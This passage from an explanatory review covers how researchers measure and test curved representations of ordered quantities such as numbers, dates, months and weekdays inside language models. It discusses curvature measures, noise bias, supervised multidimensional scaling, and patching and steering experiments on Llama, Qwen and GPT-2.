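As a second check, the researcher can split the documents into halves, as for the encoding residual, find the second component in one half, and project the averages from the other half onto it. If the bend is real, the same arch appears in both halves. A wave produced by noise points in an arbitrary direction among thousands, so it almost disappears in the other half. In the smoothed example, its variance would be hundreds of times smaller there.

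Shuffling can also expose artefacts. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation* examines recordings in which the principal components appeared to rotate over time. The rotation remained after the researchers shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron, so it didn't depend on how the neurons responded together to each condition.

Components that come only from noise should also be useless to the network. Kitouni and colleagues kept the first few components at a given layer, set the others to zero and ran the rest of the network. Relatively few components were enough to recover most of its accuracy in predicting the binding energy of atomic nuclei. This is evidence that the network uses the subspace those components span, but a straight encoding in that subspace could give the same result, so the simulation is still needed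 to show that the encoding is curved.

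## Measuring curvature and comparing candidate shapes

Counting dimensions can show that an encoding bends, but not how sharply or into what shape. Researchers can measure the sharpness directly on the centroid curve. To identify the shape, they compare the distances between activations with those a candidate shape, such as a line or circle, would produce.

### Path length, turning angle and curvature

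The simplest measure is path length divided by the chord, the straight-line distance between the two ends. If μ₁, μ₂, …, μ_N are the average activations in order of value, the ratio is

(‖μ₂ − μ₁‖ + ‖μ₃ − μ₂‖ + … + ‖μ_N − μ_{N−1}‖) / ‖μ_N − μ₁‖.

The ratio of arc length to chord is 1 for a straight encoding with its values in order, however uneven the spacing. For a semicircle it is π/2, or about 1.57. The parabola (z, z²) has a length of 2.96 between z = −1 and z = 1, and its ends are 2 apart, so its ratio is 1.48. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses the same ratio to describe the path of a single word's activation through a model's layers. The ratio is useless for a closed loop such as the months, because the chord between its ends is close to zero.

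The turning angle measures bending locally. If s₁ and s₂ are successive steps along the path, it is

θ = arccos( s₁·s₂ / (‖s₁‖ ‖s₂‖) ),

which is zero where the path continues straight ahead. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, average this angle over a path of brain activity. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) does the same for the path of a model's activations from token to token. The average depends on how many points the path has. The semicircle turns by 1.8 degrees at each point with 100 values and by 20 degrees with ten. The sum of the angles changes much less, from 178 to 160 degrees, so it is a better basis for comparing datasets.

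*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* also uses Menger curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the circle through three neighbouring points. But the paper first scales every step between points to length one, so the curvature equals 2 sin(θ/2) and contains the same information as the turning angle θ.

The third measure requires a smooth curve φ(z), usually a spline fitted to the averages. Curvature is the rate at which the curve's direction changes per unit of length:

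κ = ‖part of φ″ perpendicular to φ′‖ / ‖φ′‖².

On the logarithmic line, φ″ is nonzero but points along the line, so κ is zero. A fitted curve also gives a path length. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) divides the stretch of curve between two averages into 150 pieces and adds up their lengths.

| Encoding | Path length / chord | Total turning | Curvature |
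|---|---|---|---|
| Even line | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| Logarithmic line | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| Semicircle | 1.57 | 180° | 1 everywhere |
| Parabola | 1.48 | 127° | 2 in the middle, 0.18 at the ends |
| Ten separate groups | 9 | 960° | undefined |

All three measures distinguish uneven spacing from bending, which a probe's R² can't do. The isolated groups get the most extreme values even though there is no curve, because each of the eight turns between groups is 120 degrees. A very high ratio is therefore a reason to check for isolated groups.

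These measures still depend on the scale of each coordinate. Dividing the parabola's second coordinate by ten lowers the ratio to 1.007, which would be hard to distinguish from a line's. The total turning is still 23 degrees, so it is more sensitive to a gentle bend than the ratio is.

### Noise makes straight lines look bent

Noise lengthens every step and adds turns. Suppose neighbouring averages on a straight line are a distance δ apart, and each average has independent noise whose variance, added up over all entries, is v. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the measured step is close to √(δ² + 2v), and the turning angle satisfies

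cos θ ≈ (δ² − v) / (δ² + 2v).

The −v in the numerator arises because successive steps share an average, the middle point. If noise pushes that point to one side, the first step goes out to it and the second comes back. When noise dominates, cos θ approaches −½, so the measured angle approaches 120 degrees whatever the true shape.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, derive the same limit for signals that fluctuate over time. If each value depends on the previous one with strength ρ, the average turning angle is arccos((ρ − 1)/2), which is 120 degrees for pure noise (ρ = 0). They scanned the brains of people listening to stories. In one example subject, the direct estimates were above 100 degrees in all four regions and did not clearly differ between them. In their simulations, averaging ten repeats reduced the bias but didn't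 remove it.

The noisy even line from earlier sections, with 100 activations for each of its 100 values, shows how large the effect can be in a language model. Its v is 0.41 and its δ is only 0.02. The measured path is about 90 long and the measured chord is 2.2. Although the encoding is perfectly straight, the ratio is about 41 and the turning angle is 120 degrees.

Averaging more activations helps slowly. To bring the false turning angle below 10 degrees, v must be under about half a percent of δ², which would take about 20 million activations per value. Wider steps are more effective. Grouping the numbers into ten bins of ten gives each average 1,000 activations and makes the steps ten times longer, which lowers the ratio to 1.71 and the angle to 90 degrees. The ratio is still higher than the noiseless semicircle's, so averaging alone is not enough here.

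A spline smooths out some of this noise, but curvature is especially sensitive to what remains. A ripple of height 0.01 with about ten waves across the even line adds only 2 percent to the line's length. But it produces curvatures of up to 9, compared with 1 on the semicircle, because taking the second derivative multiplies the ripple by the square of its frequency. Stronger smoothing removes the ripple but also flattens real bends.

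Splitting the activations into two halves removes the bias, as it does for the encoding residual. Let s₁ᴬ be the first step measured in half A, s₁ᴮ the same step measured in half B, and so on. The inner product s₁ᴬ·s₁ᴮ then equals the true squared length on average, and s₁ᴬ·s₂ᴮ equals the true inner product of successive steps. The researcher can then compute the angle from

cos θ ≈ s₁ᴬ·s₂ᴮ / √( (s₁ᴬ·s₁ᴮ)(s₂ᴬ·s₂ᴮ) ).

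These estimates can be too noisy to use even when they are unbiased. With 100 values in the example above, the standard deviation of each inner product is over 60 times the true squared step. With ten bins, the standard deviation is about 0.003 and the true squared step is 0.041, so the method works well.

Hénaff and colleagues corrected for the bias with a simulated null. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of macaques while showing them the frames of short videos. Some of these videos faded from the first frame to the last, so their path through the space of pixel values was almost straight. For one of them, the pixel path turned by 1 degree on average. Simulated neurons with realistic noise and the same underlying curvature as the pixel path gave an average estimate of 6 degrees, and the real neurons gave 88. They subtracted the null's average and reported a relative curvature of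 82 degrees.

For a language model, the simulation that randomly flips the signs of the residuals around a straight line can provide the null distribution. It is better for testing whether a bend exists than for measuring its size, because noise pulls the estimated angles for both straight and curved encodings towards 120 degrees. With heavy noise, the estimates differ by much less than the true angles do.

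### Distances along the curve

Modell and colleagues used path length to study how far apart the years of the twentieth century are in GPT-2-small's representation. They took activations from layer 7 and used a sparse dictionary to isolate the part that represents years. Each vector had length one.

To estimate path length without fitting a curve, they built a neighbour graph. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, the smallest number that kept the whole graph connected, and gave each link its straight-line length. The distance between two activations is the length of the shortest route along the links. Ranking the years by their distance from the average activation for 1900 gave a Kendall correlation of 0.97 with calendar order, which means about 98.5 percent of pairs of years were in the right order.

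Modell and colleagues then tested whether distances along the curve are proportional to distances in time. Their argument starts from the fact that two vectors u and v of length one satisfy ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). Suppose that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between the values, and that g decreases from g(0) = 1. Then

‖u − v‖² ≈ −2g′(0)·d²,

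so every short step has a length proportional to d. Adding up the short steps shows that path length on the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times the distance between the values. The similarity of distant values can follow any pattern at all.

This suggests two tests of a candidate distance:

- Cosine similarity should be a decreasing function of the squared candidate distance, at least near zero. Modell and colleagues measure this with Chatterjee's coefficient, which is 1 if one variable exactly determines the other.
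- Distance along the neighbour graph should be proportional to the candidate distance, which gives a Pearson correlation of 1.

The number of years between two dates failed these tests. Plotted against graph distance, it showed no straight-line relationship, because recent years were further apart in graph distance than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out. For the new distance, Chatterjee's coefficient was 0.84 and the Pearson correlation was 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and about 69 percent of the curve's length comes after 1950.

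The high correlation is weaker evidence for the logarithmic scale than it looks, because even if that scale were exactly right, plain differences in years would still have a correlation of 0.93 with distances along the curve. Any two distances that increase together will correlate strongly, so the plot is better evidence against equal spacing than the correlations are. The pairs also overlap, since the path from 1900 to 1950 is part of the path from 1900 to 1999. In a related test, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* leaves out pairs of points that lie on the same path between two averages, because they would inflate the correlation. Modell and colleagues also chose the logarithm after seeing that plain differences failed, though the release date left them little room to adjust it.

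These tests measure spacing and cannot detect bends. A straight line with logarithmic spacing would also pass them, because path length and straight-line distance are the same on a line. The evidence that the years lie on a curve is that they weave through three dimensions when plotted on their principal components.

A single false link in the neighbour graph between distant parts of the curve creates a shortcut, which makes every route that uses it too short. Modell and colleagues warn that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. A curve like the one Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts is especially at risk, because the representations of some counts that are far apart are more similar than those of counts at intermediate distances. Noise makes routes too long, because it lengthens every link.

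Modell and colleagues ran the same tests on OpenAI text embeddings. For the days of the year, distance around a circle had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with graph distance. For colour names, a circle of hues was only weakly plausible.

A poor match with one candidate shape doesn't show that a quantity lacks an orderly shape. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, compared distances between activations for colour descriptions with distances in CIE-LAB, a colour space where distances approximate the differences people see. Across six models, the similarity was only 0.0 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It peaked before the late layers, and at the peak layers linear probes still classified colours with up to 96.7 percent accuracy. The models may well arrange colours by some other distance, such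 as one based on how people use the words.

### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned the comparison of candidates into a standard procedure. Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) looks for a linear projection W of the activations in which distances match those of a candidate shape. It aims to minimise the loss

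Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )²

over all pairs of items, where xᵢ is an activation, yᵢ is its label and d is the candidate distance. Minimising this directly is expensive, so the method solves a simpler problem in three steps:

1. Put the squared candidate distances in a table D and compute B = −½HDH, where H subtracts the average from each row and column.
2. Take the three largest eigenvalues of B and multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. This gives every label a position in three dimensions. For the circle candidate, the positions form a circle.
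3. Fit a ridge regression that predicts these positions from the activations.

As Tiblias and colleagues point out, the last step is an ordinary linear probe. It predicts a point on the candidate shape instead of the quantity itself.

The score for a candidate is its stress on held-out items,

S = Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ) )² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)².

A perfect match gives a stress, S, of 0. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so a higher score means a better match, and a score of 2.3 means a stress of 0.10.

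They applied SMDS to short prompts that link each of three people to a date, duration or other expression of time, followed by a question such as which person came first. They recorded activations at several positions, including the last token of the prompt. The table gives the candidate distances and the scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over 500 random resamples of the data. δ is the difference between two labels, and the labels usually run from 0 to 1.

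| Candidate | Distance | Date in the year | Duration | Year of a historical event | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 6.31 |
| Logarithmic line | difference in log y | 1.23 | 2.94 | 1.74 | 6.23 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 2.15 | 2.10 | 1.99 | 6.55 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | the same, with log y | 1.96 | 2.35 | 1.92 | 6.43 |
| Circle, straight across | 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 2.27 | 1.87 | 1.71 | 6.52 |
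| Circle, along the edge | shorter way round | 2.21 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 2.92 |
| Clusters | 0 if equal, otherwise 1 | 0.46 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 6.85 |

Dates best matched a circle, durations matched a logarithmic line, historical years matched a semicircle, and seasons matched separate clusters. Each category's best match was the same in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Tiblias and colleagues caution that the durations in their prompts, such as one day, two weeks or three years, are themselves spaced roughly logarithmically. The dataset could therefore have produced the logarithmic line.

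The best shape also depended on the task. The prompts about dates and seasons contained the same kinds of sentences and differed only in the question at the end. Dates formed a circle when the question was who came first, and clusters when it was who did something in a given season. The model may therefore encode the same quantity in a different shape when the prompt changes.

For cities, Tiblias and colleagues compared a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere and distance along the Earth's surface. The sphere had the best score in all three models they tested. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it scored 2.29, and no other candidate scored above 2.12. This is some evidence against a flat encoding, since a linear probe can't recover a sphere's three coordinates from a flat map. But a flat map also separates nearby places on opposite sides of the 180th meridian, so part of the sphere's advantage could come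 from keeping those places close together.

Shuffling the labels showed that SMDS doesn't find structure in everything. When each prompt about durations had two labels, the length and the starting day, a flat plane scored 2.17 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the true labels and 0.47 with shuffled ones. The difference was similar in the two other models. The p-value was 0.031 in all three models, the lowest a one-sided test of this kind can give with five folds.

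### Why the scores are close together

In the table, the circle's score for dates is only 0.12 above the semicircle's, with a stress of 0.104 for the circle and 0.117 for the semicircle. The artificial encodings show why such small differences are normal. Without noise, the matching candidate has a stress of 0, while the semicircle candidate has a stress of 0.017 on the even line and the line candidate has a stress of 0.014 on the semicircle. Choosing the wrong shape therefore adds less than 0.02 to the stress, while noise and other errors bring the total to more than 0.10 in the experiments on dates and historical years.

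To decide between close candidates, Tiblias and colleagues first split the data into ten folds, five times, and ranked the candidates on each split. They used a Friedman test to check whether the ranks differed more than chance would allow, then a Nemenyi test to find which candidates differed. In most tasks, the winner was not clearly better than the candidates ranked second to fourth. When they repeated the tests on the 500 resamples, the winner was significantly better in every task except one.

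The 500 resamples behind the second result all come from the same few hundred prompts, but the test treats each resample as a new observation. With enough resamples, the test will detect any stable difference, however small. The result therefore shows that the ranking is reliable for those prompts, but not that it would hold for differently worded ones.

The exception was a question about whether an event fell in a warm or a cold month. Two labels give only one distance to match, so six of the seven candidates scored the same. The seventh, the circle measured straight across, scored 0 because it puts labels 0 and 1 at the same point.

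The candidates also have different baselines. If a projection contains no information and every pair of items ends up the same distance apart, the score with the best choice of that distance is 1.10 for a line, 1.27 for a semicircle and 1.66 for a circle, because distances on a circle vary less relative to their size. The effect shows up in the prompts about the time of day. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 1.21 and the line 0.72, but the circle still scored 0.99 with shuffled labels, more than the line did with the true ones. Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels only for the winning shape. A fairer comparison would subtract each candidate's own shuffled score.

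A more basic limitation is that SMDS is a linear probe, so it tests whether some projection of the activations has the candidate shape and ignores everything outside that projection. As long as the probe's estimates are in the right order, the stress for the line candidate is 1 − R², so the parabola gets a perfect score as a line. Modell and colleagues found a real example of structure that a projection can hide in Mistral 7B, where the days of the week and the months look like circles in two principal components but weave up and down in the third.

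SMDS can also mistake separate groups for a line. In three dimensions, at most four points can all be the same distance apart. For the ten artificial groups, the cluster candidate is correct, but its stress is therefore at least 0.18, while the line's is only 0.01. Tiblias and colleagues chose three dimensions because their clustered tasks had at most four labels. For dates, their cluster candidate put every pair of different days at distance 1, which no three-dimensional projection can closely match. Its low score therefore doesn't rule out a code with a separate direction for each month, and a linear probe could arrange twelve such directions in a circle. Leaving one month out of training would test this.

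The winning shape is also only the best of the candidates tested. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that when no candidate clearly wins, the right shape may be missing or the model may use several shapes at once. None of the seven candidates resembles the rippled, six-dimensional curve for character counts, but if SMDS were applied to that curve with only these candidates, one of them would still be ranked first.

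### Whether a feature splits into simpler parts

A plane of activations that looks two-dimensional may combine two unrelated one-dimensional features, such as latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues developed two tests for this, based on rotating the axes of a feature f to divide its coordinates into two parts, a and b. They call the feature reducible if some rotation and shift gives one of two results:

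- *Separable*: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- *Mixture*: some of the time b is constant and only a varies, and the rest of the time the feature takes values that don't overlap with these.

Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations,

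S(f) = min I(a; b).

It is zero if the feature separates completely. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band:

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] ).

Here v is a direction, c is a shift, and ε sets the width of the band, with ε = 0.1 in their tests. If most of the points have the same value along one direction, they fit in the band and the index is high. The index is 0.9 for the ten separate groups, because nine of them have a value of zero along any one group's direction. It is only about 0.22 for points spread evenly around a circle.

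To estimate the separability index in two dimensions, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 rotation angles. At each angle they divide the plane into a 40 by 40 grid, count the points in each cell and compute the mutual information from the counts. With few points the estimate is too high, because most of the 1,600 cells are empty and the coordinates look related by chance. Engels and colleagues find the mixture index by gradient descent, replacing the sharp edge of the band with a soft one that gradually hardens.

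They applied both tests to GPT-2-small. They grouped the directions in a sparse dictionary into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and averaged each index over planes of neighbouring principal components. They then ranked the clusters by (1 − M_ε) × S. The days of the week came 9th, the months 28th and the years of the twentieth century 15th. When the two indices were combined another way, the days came 8th, the months 105th and the years 12th. The months' rank depends heavily on how the indices are combined, though all three clusters stay near the top.

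For a single known quantity z, the separability index can also help detect a bend. On a curve, both coordinates depend on z, so each contains information about the other at every rotation. If the encoding is straight and the noise is independent, one rotation puts z on one axis and only noise on the other, so the index is close to zero. But if the noise is larger at some values of z than at others, the two coordinates are still related, and the index is positive even when the encoding is straight.

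A high score doesn't identify the shape or show whether the points between two neighbouring weekdays represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues note that their definitions are purely statistical and that the degree of reducibility they give is partly subjective. Their tests also examine only two dimensions at a time, so they could miss features that need more.

### Ordered quantities in Gemma and Qwen

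Bassi and Tomar examined whether other ordered quantities show the kind of curve that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts. In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, they averaged the activations for each value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance.

| Quantity | Values | Components for 90% | Best test score of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
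| Depth of nested brackets | 0–10 | 1 | accuracy 0.53–0.57 |
| Column in a table | 0–8 | 1 | accuracy 0.98–1.00 |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | 2–3 | accuracy 0.94–0.95 |
| Row in a table | 0–14 | 1–4 | accuracy 0.75–0.82 |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar found clean one-dimensional structure for brackets and table columns. They attribute this to the model being able to compute these values from the token itself. Rows and indentation require information from other positions and usually took up more dimensions. The sizes of numbers showed no clear order in the leading components, though a probe could partly read them. Bassi and Tomar call this pattern tentative because it rests on four tasks.

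The bracket and column encodings each have more than 90 percent of their variance in one component, compared with 84 percent for a semicircle. By this measure they are nearly straight, with at most a gentle bend, although they have been described as a replication of the curved manifold for character counts. The character counts needed six components to reach 95 percent of the variance.

Calling the encoding of bracket depth straight may go too far. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activation for depth 0 pointed in a different direction from the others, while those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. A single component can then hold most of the variance just by separating depth 0 from the rest. The probe's accuracy was at least 99 percent in training but little more than half that on new tokens, so there is little evidence that the model places the depths in order along a line. In Qwen3-4B,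 the first component's share of the variance for rows and indentation jumped to nearly 100 percent in the middle layers. One value with an unusually large average activation could cause such a jump, so the analysis is worth repeating without the value 0.

Noise could also be a simpler explanation for the high component count for the sizes of numbers. Numbers in the hundreds of millions are rare in ordinary text, so their averages probably rest on few examples and are very noisy, which adds components. Comparing the results with a straight-line null would show how many of the four or five components are real.

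Bassi and Tomar also compared distances before and after each attention head projects the averages into the space it uses to match tokens. Their twist score is one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so it is zero if the projection only changes the overall scale. The highest score for brackets in any model was 0.13. In Qwen3-4B, scores reached 0.80 for indentation and 0.72 for the sizes of numbers. The heads with high scores for indentation kept the levels in order along their main direction (rank correlation of at least 0.77), but those with high scores for numbers did not (at most 0.23). A high twist score therefore does not by itself show that a head is building an ordered curve.

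*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) also found that order depends on the kind of quantity. In a pretrained language model, size adjectives, from diminutives to "enormous" and "gigantic", had the tightest ordering of the groups tested. Each ordered concept occupied its own subspace, so the shape measured for one quantity does not reliably predict the shape of another.

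## Interventions that show which geometry the model uses

A researcher can know the exact shape of an encoding without knowing which part of it the later layers use. Suppose a model places the whole numbers from 1 to 100 on the artificial semicircle. A later layer could be a one-direction reader, which uses only the first coordinate, since that coordinate rises steadily from 1 to 100. It could instead be an angle reader, which compares the activation with the vector for each number and picks the number with the largest inner product, so its choice depends on the activation's angle. Both readers return the right number everywhere on the semicircle, so no measurement of those activations can distinguish them. An intervention can, because it creates activations for which the two readers return different numbers.

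### A circle that the model does not calculate with

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it computes the month six months after August by ordinary addition, not by moving halfway round the circle. August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

The main evidence comes from swapping activations between tasks. At layer 18 of 32, the researchers copied a small part of the last token's activation from one prompt to another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from questions about months into addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and the swap never led it to answer with a month.

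Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so a circle of twelve months would put them at the same point. But when the representation of each sum was swapped into an addition prompt, the model gave different numbers. Probes couldn't reliably detect the circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

The model does add with circles, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons at layer 18 that write to these circles. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent.

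### Chords, curves and single-direction swaps

One way to test which geometry a model uses is to move an activation between two values by two routes. If μ_a and μ_b are the average activations for values a and b, and φ̂ is a curve fitted through all the averages, the routes are

chord(t) = (1 − t)μ_a + tμ_b

curve(t) = φ̂((1 − t)a + tb),

with t running from 0 to 1. At each step the researcher replaces the model's activation with the point on the route, runs the remaining layers and records the output. The table shows what would happen between the smallest and largest numbers in two of the artificial encodings.

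| Encoding | Reader | Output along the chord | Output along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | one direction | every number in order | every number in order |
| Semicircle | angle | jumps from 1 to 100 | every number in order |
| Ten separate groups | best-matching group | jumps from the first group to the last | every group in order |

The angle reader jumps because the chord runs through the centre of the circle, where every number has an inner product of zero. The number with the largest inner product changes from 1 to 100 as the chord crosses the centre. On a shorter chord that spans 120 degrees, the angle reader still passes through every number in order, but the activation shrinks to half its length in the middle, which makes the output less certain. Sarfati and colleagues saw this milder effect when they steered along a chord, which made the predictions too spread out.

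A jump in the model's output along the chord is evidence that the later layers use more than one direction, but it doesn't show that the encoding is a continuous curve, because separate groups of activations would produce the same jump. Ordered outputs along a fitted curve are also weak evidence of a continuous curve, because the fitted curve usually passes through or near the average activation for every value. If inserting the average for 50 makes the model answer 50, and the same holds for the other values, a path through the averages in order will produce the answers in order, regardless of what lies between the averages.

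The other design changes only one direction. If u is a direction of length one, x is the activation in the current run and x′ is the activation from a run with another value, the swap is

x_new = x + u(u·x′ − u·x).

Consider the semicircle again, and suppose we copy the first coordinate from a run with the number 100 into a run with the number 50. The activation for 100 is close to (1, 0) and the one for 50 is close to (0, 1), so the patched activation is close to (1, 1). A reader that uses only the first coordinate returns 100, while one that uses the angle returns 75, because the angle of (1, 1) is halfway between the angles for 50 and 100.

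This difference is visible only if the output can show an intermediate value. If the task were to decide whether the number exceeds 60, both readers' answers would change, and the swap would look completely successful for both.

### Steering Llama between days, months, letters and ages

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, compares chords and curves in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts were simple addition problems, such as finding the day four days after Monday, or Bob's age if he is five years older than Alice. The researchers intervened at layer 28, at the last token before the answer. They averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer and fitted a spline through the averages in 64 principal components. They fitted a second spline to the average output probabilities for each answer, which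 gave a curve of natural outputs.

The table shows how strongly distances between activations correlated with distances along the output curve, and how far the outputs were from natural ones during steering. The researchers measured the second quantity by summing −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) over 50 steps, where p is the model's output distribution at each step and q is the nearest point on the output curve. Each term is zero if p and q are identical.

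| Quantity | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight distance | Departure from natural outputs, curve | Departure from natural outputs, chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

If the encoding were straight, distances along the curve would equal straight-line distances, so the two correlations would be equal. The large difference for ages is therefore evidence that the encoding bends. A gentle arc would be far from enough to produce that difference, because the two kinds of distance have a correlation of 0.99 even on a semicircle.

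The correlations of 0.999 are less informative. Path length adds up step by step, so distances along any two ordered paths with roughly equal steps are nearly proportional. The ten separate groups would get a perfect correlation if the model's output were just the group's name, even though no curve connects them.

Steering along the curve moved probability steadily through neighbouring answers, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering along the chord made probability jump between answers that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some chords, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single day, month, letter or age.

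The two steering methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Curve steering changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Chord steering replaced the whole activation with a blend of two averages, which removed everything specific to the prompt. This difference could explain some of the chord's less natural outputs, though it is unlikely to explain the jumps. Running chord steering within the same 64 components would show how much the difference matters.

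Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They started from a straight line between two averages and searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural output curve. The activation curve accounted for 47 to 78 percent of the variation in the resulting paths, depending on the task, but only 23 to 42 percent of the variation in straight lines. This is better evidence than the ordered outputs, because the search did not have to pass through the averages.

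By layer 28 the model has already computed its answer. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of answers at the last token only from layers 22 to 25, in the same model and with similar questions. The steering experiments therefore show which geometry the last few layers use to turn an answer into a word, but not which geometry the model used to calculate that answer.

In a follow-up, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learned curved paths without labelled averages. Steering along these paths reliably led the model to the target answer on four arithmetic tasks. The outputs were more natural than those of other steering methods only when the set of possible answers was fairly small.

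### How Qwen compares two numbers

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found a curved encoding where a single direction through it is enough to control the model's answer. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers, and it answers correctly for every pair. The numbers lie on a visible curve in the principal components of layer 13.

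According to Hindupur and colleagues, the model makes the comparison in five steps:

1. At layer 13, the model encodes the first number y₁ along a direction u at that number's token, and the second number y₂ along a direction v₂ at its own token.
2. At layer 14, one attention head copies the first number to the second number's token, where it lies along a new direction v₁.
3. The sum v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂) places each pair of numbers on a plane. A straight line across this plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is.
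4. Six neurons at layer 14 respond to limited regions of the plane, such as a certain range of one number or pairs that are close together.
5. Six neurons at layer 15 combine these local results and write the answer to the comparison along a single direction.

The swaps that support this account use three numbers, such as 99, 61 and 12. The model first compares 99 with 61, and the researchers save the activation for 99. When the model then compares 12 with 61, they replace the component along u in the activation for 12 with the saved one. If the model relies on that component, it should now treat the first number as larger and answer 12, which it does. The swap therefore changes which position the model picks without changing the number stored there.

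Expecting 12 makes the test stricter than expecting 99 would, because a swap that only copied the digits of 99 could not produce 12. The table gives the share of 400 test cases in which the model generated the full predicted number.

| What the researchers swapped | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction u, at the first number | 0.940 | – |
| Direction v₁, in the attention head's output | 0.460 | 0.000 |
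| Direction v₁, just before the layer 14 neurons | 0.710 | – |
| Direction v₂ | 0.000 | 0.785 |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂ | 0.810 | 0.940 |
| Whole layer 13 activation, at the changed number | 0.003 | 0.115 |

Swapping only the direction v₂ works much better than swapping the whole activation, because v₂ carries size with much less information about the digits. In one case, the model was comparing 55 with 33, and the researchers replaced the whole activation for 33 with the one for 70. The model answered 30, a mixture of 33 and 70.

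The encoding along these directions is straight but not evenly spaced. The functions f₁ and f₂ can be nonlinear, and the position along u rises roughly with the logarithm of the number. The model can still compare two numbers using one direction for each, because any increasing function f preserves their order.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking task needs a response that peaks at a particular gap between two numbers, and the model produces that peak using the bend in its character-count encoding. Qwen's neurons, by contrast, can respond to a limited range of a straight encoding because the neurons are nonlinear. A model can therefore compute a peaked function with or without a bend in the encoding.

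The swap results have limits. The three numbers in each test case were at least 10 apart and had different first digits, so the bend could still matter for comparing 61 with 63. The output also has only two likely answers, so a swap that moved the number only part of the way could still change which one the model prefers. A further experiment reduces the second concern. The researchers set the two coordinates on the plane to a grid of values, and the model's preference changed in a regular way, with lines of equal preference roughly parallel to the boundary between the two answers.

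Hindupur and colleagues trained the direction u to change the model's answer, and this kind of training can find a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. They trained u on 128 examples and tested it on different ones, and a second training run found almost the same direction. The direction v₂ is the top principal component, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

The swaps also show only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer. The model may also compare the numbers in other ways, including some that use the bend. Swapping everything except u while keeping the digits fixed would test this. The evidence is weaker with three numbers, because swaps along single directions shifted the model's preferences but often did not change its answer.

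### Whether the points between two days mean anything

A curve fitted to the weekdays includes points with no data, such as those between Monday and Tuesday. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a model uses those points. They steered Llama-3.1-8B around the ring of weekdays at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output changed in seven steps: it stayed nearly constant near each day and shifted quickly between days.

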